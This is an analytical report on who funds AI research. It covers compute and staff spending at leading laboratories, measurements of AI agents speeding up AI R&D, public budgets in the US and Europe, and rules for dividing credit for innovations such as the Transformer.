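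The remaining 80–90% pays for synthetic data and models that are never released, as well as for testing ideas, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since they involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs get twice as many operations from each dollar, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into them would correspond to about 17% of the FLOP.

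Even so, OpenAI's $4.5 billion is more than a thousand times the $3.3 million it would cost to repeat every experiment in Barnett's catalogue. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's total also covers post-training and its Sora video generator. But the gap is so large that the published experiments can only be a tiny part of what leading developers pay to find and confirm improvements. OpenAI's spending has also been growing, and in a separate article Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for its research and development compute in 2025.

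### Researchers

Laboratories' research payrolls are harder to estimate than their spending on compute. Even the number of researchers depends on the definition. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. If we assume 1,000 researchers at an average cost of $1 million each per year, the total is $1 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI's estimated spending on research and development compute in 2024. Average pay or the number of staff would have to be several times higher to match that spending.

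The payroll may understate how much depends on a few people. Six of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue come from papers with only one or two authors. Some names also recur in his references. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper with seven others and wrote the paper that introduced SwiGLU alone. Rico Sennrich co-wrote the papers on byte-pair encoding and RMSNorm. Mohammad Shoeybi, Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro co-wrote the papers on three of the methods for training across many chips, and Samyam Rajbhandari, Olatunji Ruwase and Yuxiong He co-wrote the papers on another two. Together, these eight people contributed to nine innovations, a quarter of the catalogue.

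This is evidence of concentrated resources as well as talent, because the two groups that worked on training across many chips needed hardware that most researchers didn't have. Author lists also leave out some contributors, and the catalogue contains no secret innovations. We can't tell from it whether paying a star researcher to change employers speeds up the field or only moves the discovery to another company.

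AI systems may already be reducing the demand for junior researchers. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

### AI systems as a research input

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for 3.1 eight-hour days per human working day. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI output per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage each used over $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000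 and $1.75 million respectively, so some researchers' AI assistance may cost as much as employing them.

These figures measure use, and agents can run for a long time without achieving much. OpenAI's data on success rates are more informative. They rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

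Anthropic's main measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. This is the second-highest level on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based this measure on Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check how it classified the tasks.

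A share of tasks is not a share of progress. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work, the total may speed up only slightly. Computer scientists express this limit as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding took 60% of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, the researcher would work about 2.1 times faster overall. If AI made coding instant, the researcher would still work only 2.5 times faster.

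Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Human review has also become a bottleneck.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated from these figures that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that each line of code was as good as those written before 2025 and that the code was no wordier. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that AI helps with difficult code as well as routine code. An Epoch AI study that Kwa co-wrote found that contributors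 to OpenAI's Codex codebase merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

Another of Anthropic's tests also shows a gap between carrying out research and choosing what to do next. Staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked Claude Mythos Preview to suggest the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% result is weak evidence of good judgment, because staff had deliberately picked moments when the researcher made a mistake.

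Anthropic also had a group of agents work on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Human ideas have the same problem, which makes them expensive to confirm.

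### Has progress become faster?

All of these measures except the Codex study rely on figures from companies with an interest in the answer, and staff opinion is the weakest of them. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, users of the best internal model put their gain at around twelvefold. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of such a survey, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

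Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up are much lower. Zvi Mowshowitz traces how they rose during the autumn in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report released with the model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x but did not claim that the pace had doubled. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x.

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after an 11-week investigation at the company. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure is higher than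 in the system cards because METR included newer, unreleased models.

METR's broader estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks has accelerated about twofold, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers this share very uncertain. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

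The estimate also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives 1.1x to 2.9x across METR's alternative methods, and only 1.4x when the data include models from all developers. METR suggests the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

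An acceleration of 2x implies much faster algorithmic progress than one of 1.4x. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose that compute and better methods used to contribute equally to the yearly rise in the index. If the total doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, the contribution from methods must triple. An efficiency gain of 3x per year would then become 3^3, or 27x. With a 1.4x acceleration, it would become only about 7x. METR's report is therefore evidence that algorithmic progress at Anthropic has sped up, but it doesn't establish the new rate.

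Outsiders can't narrow this down, because Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

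METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI takes over other work. In August 2026, new security rules cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week, and researchers increased the chips used for other models by enough to offset about 85% of the reduction. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers already have more uses for compute than they can pursue.

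## Counting public and private money

OpenAI alone now spends several times as much on research as the American government budgets for AI research, but published estimates of the gap between public and private spending vary widely. The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They reported that American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion, about 230 times as much.

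This ratio compares one government's civilian budget with the spending of companies in every country, and the company figure covers all kinds of AI spending, not only research. The same article, Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, also gives a closer comparison. It reports that Google spent $1.5 billion on its AI subsidiary DeepMind in 2019, so one laboratory had about as much money as all the civilian agencies had for AI two years later.

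Ahmed and colleagues also found that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. They also found that industry built 11% of the largest models by parameter count in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

### Money that is not research spending

Public research spending is what governments pay for research, whether it is done in a university, a government laboratory or a company. Private research spending is what companies pay for it, out of their revenue or their investors' money. People often use larger figures for private research spending, but these measure something else.

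Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, has separate categories for private investment, corporate investment and capital expenditure. Private investment is what investors pay for stakes in private companies. Corporate investment also includes acquisitions. If a company buys an AI start-up for $1 billion, the money goes to the start-up's shareholders and may not fund any research. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the survey, private investment worldwide was $344.7 billion in 2025, or 60% of corporate investment. Corporate investment was therefore about $575 billion, including about $230 billion in acquisitions and other deals.

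Private investment can also go unspent. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the share prospectus that Zvi Mowshowitz examines in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Counting the $141.1 billion as research spending would greatly overstate that spending, even though Anthropic also paid for research out of revenue. For Google and Meta, the same measure would understate research spending because it leaves out what they spend from profits.

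Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, which serve customers as well as researchers. Adding it to research budgets can count the same chips twice. Suppose investors give a laboratory $10 billion, and the laboratory spends $6 billion of it renting chips for experiments from a cloud company that paid $5 billion for them. Investment, research spending and capital expenditure add up to $21 billion, but the laboratory has done only $6 billion of research. The overlap is large in practice. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing.

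Contracts for future computing are larger still. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts Anthropic's planned spending on computing and infrastructure at $518 billion. Tom's Hardware's later *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a total of about $800 billion for the deals named in the prospectus. Some of these deals run until 2036, Anthropic can cancel others at short notice, and much of the capacity will probably serve customers.

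### Government budgets

The most detailed American count is in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), a White House report on federal computing research. The count covers dedicated AI programmes and the AI-related part of other programmes, such as those for robotics and data analysis. The American fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

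| Federal AI research and development, $ billion | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI programmes | 2.24 | 2.36 | 1.83 |
| AI-related part of other programmes | 1.67 | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| Total | 3.91 | 4.19 | 2.82 |
| Defence department's part of the total | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Leaving out the defence department lowers the 2025 total by a fifth, to $3.3 billion, the figure given in *Innovation Lightbulb*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. Even the full total probably misses some secret research, because the supplement has no budget line for the intelligence agencies' research office and does not list the National Security Agency among the offices in its defence figures.

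But much of the total pays for research that is unlikely to make language models cheaper to train. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, account for $1.26 billion of the 2025 figure, more than any other agency. Over three-quarters of that is the AI-related part of programmes that are mainly about something else.

The total also includes some of the money for students and computers, but agencies have to judge how much of it to count as AI. In 2025 they counted $68 million of the $328 million for education and workforce training, and $230 million of the $1.9 billion for large computing systems and their applications. If a supercomputer runs both climate simulations and AI experiments, there is no obviously correct share to count. The training money is just as hard to classify, because the NSF (National Science Foundation), which funds much of American university research,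 plans AI education for people who will apply AI or work alongside it, as well as for those who will develop it.

Public spending on students also benefits the companies that hire them, and by 2020 most new AI PhDs were joining industry. That may have changed since. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a second-hand summary of the Stanford survey, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024 and that the new graduates went to academia. It is unclear whether "new graduates" here means all of them or only the increase.

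We can't easily tell how much the civilian budget has grown since 2021. If Ahmed and colleagues' $1.5 billion included the AI-related part of other programmes, the comparable figure for 2025 is $3.3 billion, and the budget has more than doubled. If it covered only dedicated programmes, the comparable figure is $1.6 billion, and the budget has barely grown.

The 2026 figures are what the President requested, and Congress often approves a very different amount. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the request for the NSF as a whole was $3.9 billion, but Congress approved $8.75 billion. Actual federal spending on AI research in 2026 is therefore probably well above $2.8 billion.

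The available figures for fiscal 2027 are also requests, and each covers a single department. Government Executive (2026) reports $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, some of it to support seven supercomputers. NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, has asked to raise its AI centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The largest request is the military's $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", a programme that received nothing in 2025 or 2026. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that this money is in the procurement budget, which pays for equipment. Adding it to the research total would double the apparent size of federal AI research, although none of it would pay for researchers.

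Scientific American reports a $5 billion pledge to promote AI in science. This pledge also needs to be counted carefully, because much of the money could go to scientists who use AI without improving it.

Comparable figures for Europe are harder to find. Ahmed and colleagues reported that the European Commission planned to spend about $1.2 billion on AI in 2021, and they cited an estimate that the public sector provided 33% of AI investment in the European Union. Stanford HAI's figure is much lower per year. It counts $3.7 billion in European public commitments from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. The British government committed $454 million in 2024.

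The European total covers only contracts, while Stanford HAI's American total of $20.4 billion for the same years covers both contracts and grants. Governments usually fund university research through grants, so the European figure probably leaves out much of that funding. The two totals are therefore a poor basis for judging whether Europe or the United States spends more on AI research.

The usual figure for China counts only private investment. According to Quartz, private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure leaves out government guidance funds, through which the state invests in companies, so it considerably understates China's total spending. Adding those funds would give a better estimate of investment but would still not measure publicly funded research.

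### Company budgets

Zitron (2026) reported on OpenAI's leaked, audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* also verified them. According to Jacobs's summary, research and development cost OpenAI $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. These are probably the best figures for any leading laboratory, although they may include ordinary product development.

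The accounts also help check the estimates in the previous section. If Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for research compute in 2024 is right, about $2.8 billion was left for staff, data and everything else, so the payroll may have been well above the $1 billion assumed earlier. For 2025, the payments to Microsoft alone exceeded the $9 billion projection that Epoch AI cited for all research compute.

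Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public. It does not disclose how it divides compute between research and customers. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate for free users, which left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. This figure excludes salaries. Reuters reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in all of 2025, including the cost of serving customers.

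Google and Meta report research and development spending for the whole company, including work on phones, headsets and advertising software, so we can't tell from their accounts how much they spend on AI research.

| Spender and period | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| US government, fiscal 2025 | $4.19 billion | Civilian and defence research; medical research that uses AI; some computers and training |
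| US government, fiscal 2026 | $2.82 billion | The same categories, as requested by the President |
| US Department of Energy, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Requested AI funding, including support for supercomputers |
| US military, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | Requested purchases of AI infrastructure; not research |
| European Commission, 2021 | $1.2 billion | Planned AI spending; leaves out national governments |
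| European governments, 2013–2024 | $3.7 billion | Public AI contracts, including British ones |
| UK government, 2024 | $0.45 billion | Public AI commitments, not only research |
| Investors in China, 2025 | $12.4 billion | Private investment; leaves out state guidance funds |
| Investors in the US, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Private investment, whatever the companies use it for |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $19.18 billion | All research and development, including compute |
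| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | Compute for training, research and internal use; no salaries |
| Google, 2019 | $1.5 billion | Spending on DeepMind only |

OpenAI's research budget for 2025 was 4.6 times the federal total for that fiscal year, and about eight times the part for dedicated AI programmes. American private investment was 68 times the federal total. The two lower ratios are more informative because they compare research with research, but they still understate private research spending, since they include only one company.

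The accounting also differs. The federal figures are budget authority, which is permission to commit money that agencies may pay out over several years, while OpenAI's figure is the cost it recorded in one year.

### Published papers and notable models

Public funders look much more important judging by conference papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identifies the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. In 2018–2022, 51% of papers listed only public or non-profit funders, 10% listed a company, and 39% had no recorded funder. The paper calls the companies "Big Tech", but the category includes any funder that is neither public nor non-profit.

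These shares are compatible with industry's dominance of large models, because acknowledgements mostly record outside grants. Researchers at Google don't usually acknowledge Google for paying their salaries, so a paper written entirely by its staff can appear to have no funding. Ahmed and colleagues looked at authors' employers instead and found that 38% of papers at leading conferences had an industry co-author in 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas found that only 11% acknowledged industry funding that year.

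Companies also keep much of their research secret or release it outside conferences, as Meta did with its first Llama model. The share of papers with acknowledged industry funding fell to 9% by 2022, and Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were turning to preprints and their own websites. Their sample also lacks NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences and the one where the Transformer paper appeared in 2017, because they could not match it in their database.

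A count of papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. Papers with industry funding received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no recorded funder. This may be because companies choose stronger projects. The link between funding and citations is also weak. The type of funding appears to account for under 2% of the variation in citations, which is the square of the 0.133 correlation. Gnewuch and Ruas give the share as 13.3%, apparently because they misread the correlation itself as the share.

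Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, the latest full year, according to Stanford HAI. Digital Applied counts 87 from industry and 7 from everyone else. The database behind Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) runs to November 26, 2026, but its count for 2026 is incomplete.

Epoch AI, which maintains that database, considers a model notable if it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost over $1 million to train. The cost and user criteria favour companies, since few universities can spend that much on one model or serve that many people.

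Epoch AI also sorts models by where their authors work, and counts a model as an industry-academia collaboration only if at least 30% of the authors come from each. If a company's staff build a model with methods from publicly funded university papers, the model counts as industry's alone.

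## Tracing who paid for the innovations that frontier models use

To find out who paid for the methods that notable models use, we have to trace the methods one at a time:

1. List the innovations that frontier models use.
2. Find the paper that introduced each one, and note where its authors worked and which funders they acknowledged.
3. Identify the earlier ideas the paper builds on, and who developed them.
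4. Choose a rule for dividing credit between the paper and its predecessors.
5. Weight each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain.

Published papers contain most of the facts needed to trace who paid for an innovation, but we have to choose the rule for dividing credit ourselves, and that choice affects the answer more than anything else.

### Thirteen papers

The table covers twelve innovations. Mixture of experts has two rows because the form that companies now use came 26 years after the original idea. The table includes LSTMs because Gundlach and colleagues measured progress relative to them, although today's leading language models are not LSTMs.

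| Innovation | Year | Where the authors worked | Main antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | MIT; University of Toronto | Earlier modular neural networks |
| LSTM | 1997 | Technical University of Munich; IDSIA, a Swiss research institute | A 1991 student thesis in Munich on why recurrent networks are hard to train |
| Neural attention | 2014 | Jacobs University Bremen; University of Montreal | Networks that translate via a fixed-length summary |
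| Adam optimizer | 2014 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | Two earlier optimizers, AdaGrad and RMSProp |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | University of Edinburgh | A 1994 method for compressing files |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 2017 | Google | The 1991 mixture of experts |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | Neural attention |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI; DeepMind | Earlier reinforcement learning from human ratings |
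| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | Zhuiyi, a Chinese company | The Transformer's position encodings |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | DeepMind | OpenAI's scaling laws (the Kaplan rule) |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford University; University at Buffalo | The Transformer's attention calculation |
| Direct preference optimization | 2023 | Stanford University | Learning from human preferences |
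| GRPO | 2024 | DeepSeek, with Tsinghua and Peking universities | PPO, an OpenAI method from 2017 |

Direct preference optimization adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers, without first training a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has a model answer the same question several times, then rewards each answer according to how its score compares with the group's average.

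Researchers at universities and research institutes wrote seven of these papers. Company staff wrote the other six, if we count GRPO as DeepSeek's. Each group has used the other's ideas. Google's Transformer built on attention research in Montreal, and Stanford's FlashAttention makes the Transformer run faster. But all five papers since 2021 build most directly on methods from companies.

The Transformer's main antecedent is arguably *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014). Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list, which worked badly for long sentences. The 2014 network used attention, which let it look back at the original sentence and focus on different words at each step. On English-French translation, this raised its BLEU score,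 a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. The network was still recurrent, and the Transformer's designers later kept attention and removed the recurrence. Alex Graves had used a similar approach in 2013 to generate handwriting, although his version could only move forward through the text.

The contributions of the two mixture-of-experts papers are easier to distinguish. The 1991 paper introduced a set of expert networks and a gating network that chooses between them. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) used up to thousands of experts but saved compute by running only a handful on each example. Google therefore has a strong claim to credit for that saving, even though the basic idea dates from 1991.

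Some innovations build on work from outside AI research. Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding in 1994 in *C Users Journal*, a magazine for programmers, as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split rare words into pieces that a translation network could handle.

### What the acknowledgements add

The acknowledgements in three of the university papers show how much a paper's funders can differ from the institutions where its authors worked.

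| Innovation | Public or non-profit support | Company support or involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Neural attention | Canada's science research council (NSERC), the Canada Research Chairs and the research organisation CIFAR; computing support from Calcul Québec and Compute Canada | Planet Intelligent Systems supported Bahdanau |
| Byte-pair encoding | The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme | The researchers cooperated with Samsung's research institute in Poland |
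| Adam | Computing on the Dutch national research infrastructure | Google DeepMind supported the work; Google also funded a doctoral fellowship |

All three papers acknowledge a company. Google's role was largest in *Adam*. Kingma and Ba (2014) wrote that their paper "would probably not have existed without the support of Google Deepmind". Someone classifying papers by affiliation would still count the 2014 version as academic. The 2017 version also lists Kingma's affiliation with OpenAI, which did not exist when the paper first appeared.

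None of the acknowledgements gives an amount, so we can't tell whether public agencies paid for nearly all of the attention research or just over half. Some support is also hard to value in money. Compute Canada, for example, runs shared computers for researchers, and any price put on computer time would depend on how else that time could have been used.

The affiliations of the other four university papers (the LSTM, the 1991 mixture of experts, FlashAttention and direct preference optimization) are not evidence of public funding. MIT and Stanford are private universities where companies, foundations and governments all pay for research. The employers probably bore most of the cost of the six company papers, since they paid the salaries and usually owned or rented the computers.

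### Counting innovations

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, traced innovations on a larger scale. They took a list of innovations from a survey of large language models, identified the earliest paper to introduce each one, and checked which innovations were used to develop the ten publicly documented language models with the most training compute as of June 2023.

| Company | Innovations introduced | Times the ten models used them |
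|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

Google, OpenAI and Meta introduced 22 of the 26 innovations, or 85%. Cottier and colleagues wanted to compare companies, so they included only innovations with at least one company affiliation and left out purely academic work such as Adam. The 85% is therefore these three companies' share of industry's innovations. If the survey had also contained ten academic innovations, for example, their share would have been 61%.

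Several other choices favour companies. Cottier and colleagues credit a company with an innovation if any author was affiliated with it. Layer normalization therefore counts as Google's, because one of its three authors, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both Google and the University of Toronto. They also dropped innovations whose origins they could not determine. Weight decay, which discourages a network from using very large weights, may go back to a Soviet mathematics paper from 1943. Dropping such innovations favours companies because old ideas are more likely to have unclear origins, and companies did less of the early research.

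The count also depends on whether a paper with several innovations counts once or several times. The original Transformer paper accounts for three of the 26 innovations: the general design, the version with an encoder and a decoder, and sinusoidal position encoding. Another Google paper accounts for two. If each paper counts once, the three companies have 19 of 23, or 83%, so this choice has little effect on their combined share. The ranking of the companies is less certain. If we left out prompting a model with examples, which Cottier and colleagues credit to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, Meta would overtake OpenAI.

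Counting how often developers use an innovation improves on counting papers, but it gives a similar ranking here because each company's innovations appear, on average, in about four of the ten models. Google and DeepMind, which had the same owner, built four of the ten models, so some of the 55 uses of Google's innovations are by its own corporate group. A count of uses also gives a small tweak the same weight as the Transformer if every developer uses both.

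### Weighting by the size of the gain

We can weight innovations by the size of their gains, using the logarithmic shares from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress up to 2023, which were 72% for the Transformer, 16% for Chinchilla and 12% for everything else. If the final authors get all the credit, companies get at least 88%, because the Transformer came from Google and Chinchilla from DeepMind. The assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs accounts for about 9 of the remaining 12 percentage points. If Google gets credit for those as well, the companies' share is about 97%.

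This calculation gives no credit to earlier research that both the old and the new method depend on. The LSTM gets none because it is the baseline. If the LSTM were 10 times as efficient as the networks before it, measuring progress from those networks instead would give it 22% of the credit and reduce the Transformer's share from 72% to 56%. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight contributed to a network's errors, also gets no credit, because both designs need it for training.

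DeepMind gets Chinchilla's 16% for correcting the Kaplan rule, which OpenAI had published only two years earlier. Developers in 2012 weren't following that rule, so part of the gain may have just undone a loss that began in 2020. An estimate of what industry added over the whole decade could reasonably leave out the 16%. Companies would still get at least 86%, because the Transformer accounts for so much of what remains.

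Crediting earlier research makes a much larger difference. If half of the Transformer's credit goes to earlier university work, industry's share falls by 36 percentage points, to between 52% and 64%, depending on who gets the 12% for other innovations.

Game theory provides an argument for choosing half. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how AlexNet combined Hinton's work on neural networks, Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet photographs and Nvidia's CUDA software, which let researchers use graphics chips for other calculations. If AlexNet needed all three to succeed, each could be credited with the entire success, and the credit would add up to 300%. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint gain, avoids this by averaging how much each contribution increases the total when it is added, across every possible order. Two indispensable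 contributions each get half the credit, and three each get a third.

For the Transformer, the two contributions would be attention and Google's redesign of the network around it. If neither would have produced any gain without the other, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. But attention might have helped an LSTM even without the redesign. Suppose attention alone would have produced a 10-fold gain, out of the Transformer's 352-fold total, and the redesign alone would have produced none. In base-10 logarithms, attention then adds 1.00 if it is counted first and 2.55 if it is counted second, for an average of about 1.77. That gives attention 70% of the Transformer's credit, and 50 points leave industry instead of the 36 under an equal split.

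Researchers could test this by training LSTMs with attention at the same sizes Gundlach and colleagues used. The result would still depend on which contributions we list. ImageNet, for instance, also relied on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Li estimated that student workers would have taken more than 18 years to label the photographs; with Mechanical Turk, it took two. If we add Mechanical Turk to AlexNet's list as a fourth indispensable contribution, companies' share of the credit rises from a third to half.

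Tracing innovations further back can also return credit to industry. Bahdanau and colleagues built on translation networks that several groups, including one at Google, had developed in 2013 and 2014. If we assigned half the credit for attention to those networks, some of it would go back to Google.

### How much later would it have come?

For funding decisions, a more useful question is how much later an innovation would have arrived without a particular funder. If another group would have invented the Transformer in 2019, Google's research brought the gain forward by two years but made no difference to the methods available in 2023. If nobody else would have invented anything like it by 2023, Google deserves credit for the full gain, minus the progress researchers would have made with LSTMs instead.

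One way to measure a contribution to an innovation is to multiply the innovation's logarithmic gain by the number of years it would have been delayed without that contribution. A one-year delay to the Transformer comes to 2.55 order-of-magnitude years, and a six-month delay to Chinchilla comes to 0.29. This measure doesn't divide a fixed total among contributors, so if losing either the Montreal group or Google alone would have delayed the Transformer by a year, each gets the full 2.55.

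The delays are guesses, but the papers contain some clues. Attention probably would have appeared soon without Bahdanau and colleagues, because Graves had already published a similar idea and several groups were working on translation networks. But the mistake in the Kaplan rule went uncorrected for two years, even though companies had strong financial reasons to find it. This suggests that the correction could have come considerably later if DeepMind had not paid for the experiments.

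| Rule | Credit to companies | Credit to universities and research institutes |
|---|---|---|
| All credit to the final authors, weighted by gain | 88–100% | 0–12% |
| Half of the Transformer's credit to earlier university work | 52–64% | 36–48% |
| Equal credit for each of the 13 papers | 46% | 54% |
| Gain multiplied by years of delay | Depends on the assumed delay | Depends on the assumed delay |

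Universities match companies in this count partly because the table deliberately includes older work such as the LSTM and the 1991 mixture of experts. Without those two, the count is six company papers to five from universities. All of these percentages also divide credit by who did the research. Dividing it by who funded the research would move some of Adam's credit to Google, for instance.

### The case for public origins

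Kathleen McKeown, a language-processing researcher at Columbia University, makes the case for public funding in Communications of the ACM's *Special Issue* (2025) on federal support for academic research. She argues that today's language models resulted from several major changes of approach over more than 30 years, starting with the move from hand-written rules towards learning from data. She credits the NSF with making many of these changes possible. She considers the students it supported perhaps its most important legacy, since they went on to lead research at universities and companies.

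The weighted calculation gives no credit for public funding of researchers' training. If a public grant pays for someone's doctorate and Google then hires them, Google gets all the credit for their later papers. Of the 1,883 people who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2023, 870 went into industry, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

Some senior people in industry also acknowledge a debt to universities. In the same special issue, three Google engineers, including Jeff Dean, discuss academia's role in the company's beginnings and in later innovations. Their account carries some weight because Google gains little by crediting universities.

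In an opinion article on the University of Chicago's website, Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann go further and claim that generative AI grew out of NSF-funded university research. They don't trace any of the innovations to particular grants. The three sets of acknowledgements above don't support an American origin either, since the public money came from Canada, the European Union and the Netherlands. Three papers are too few to refute the claim, but they do show that publicly funded research in this field wasn't always funded by the NSF.

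The American contribution is easier to see in older work. According to Stanford HAI, the NSF and the Office of Naval Research supported research on neural networks by James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who were studying how the mind works. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams later wrote the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation. McClelland has said he was never thinking about building an AI, which helps explain why a company would have been unlikely to pay for the work. However, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams were not the first to discover the basic idea of backpropagation, so it is unclear how long the field would have waited without them.

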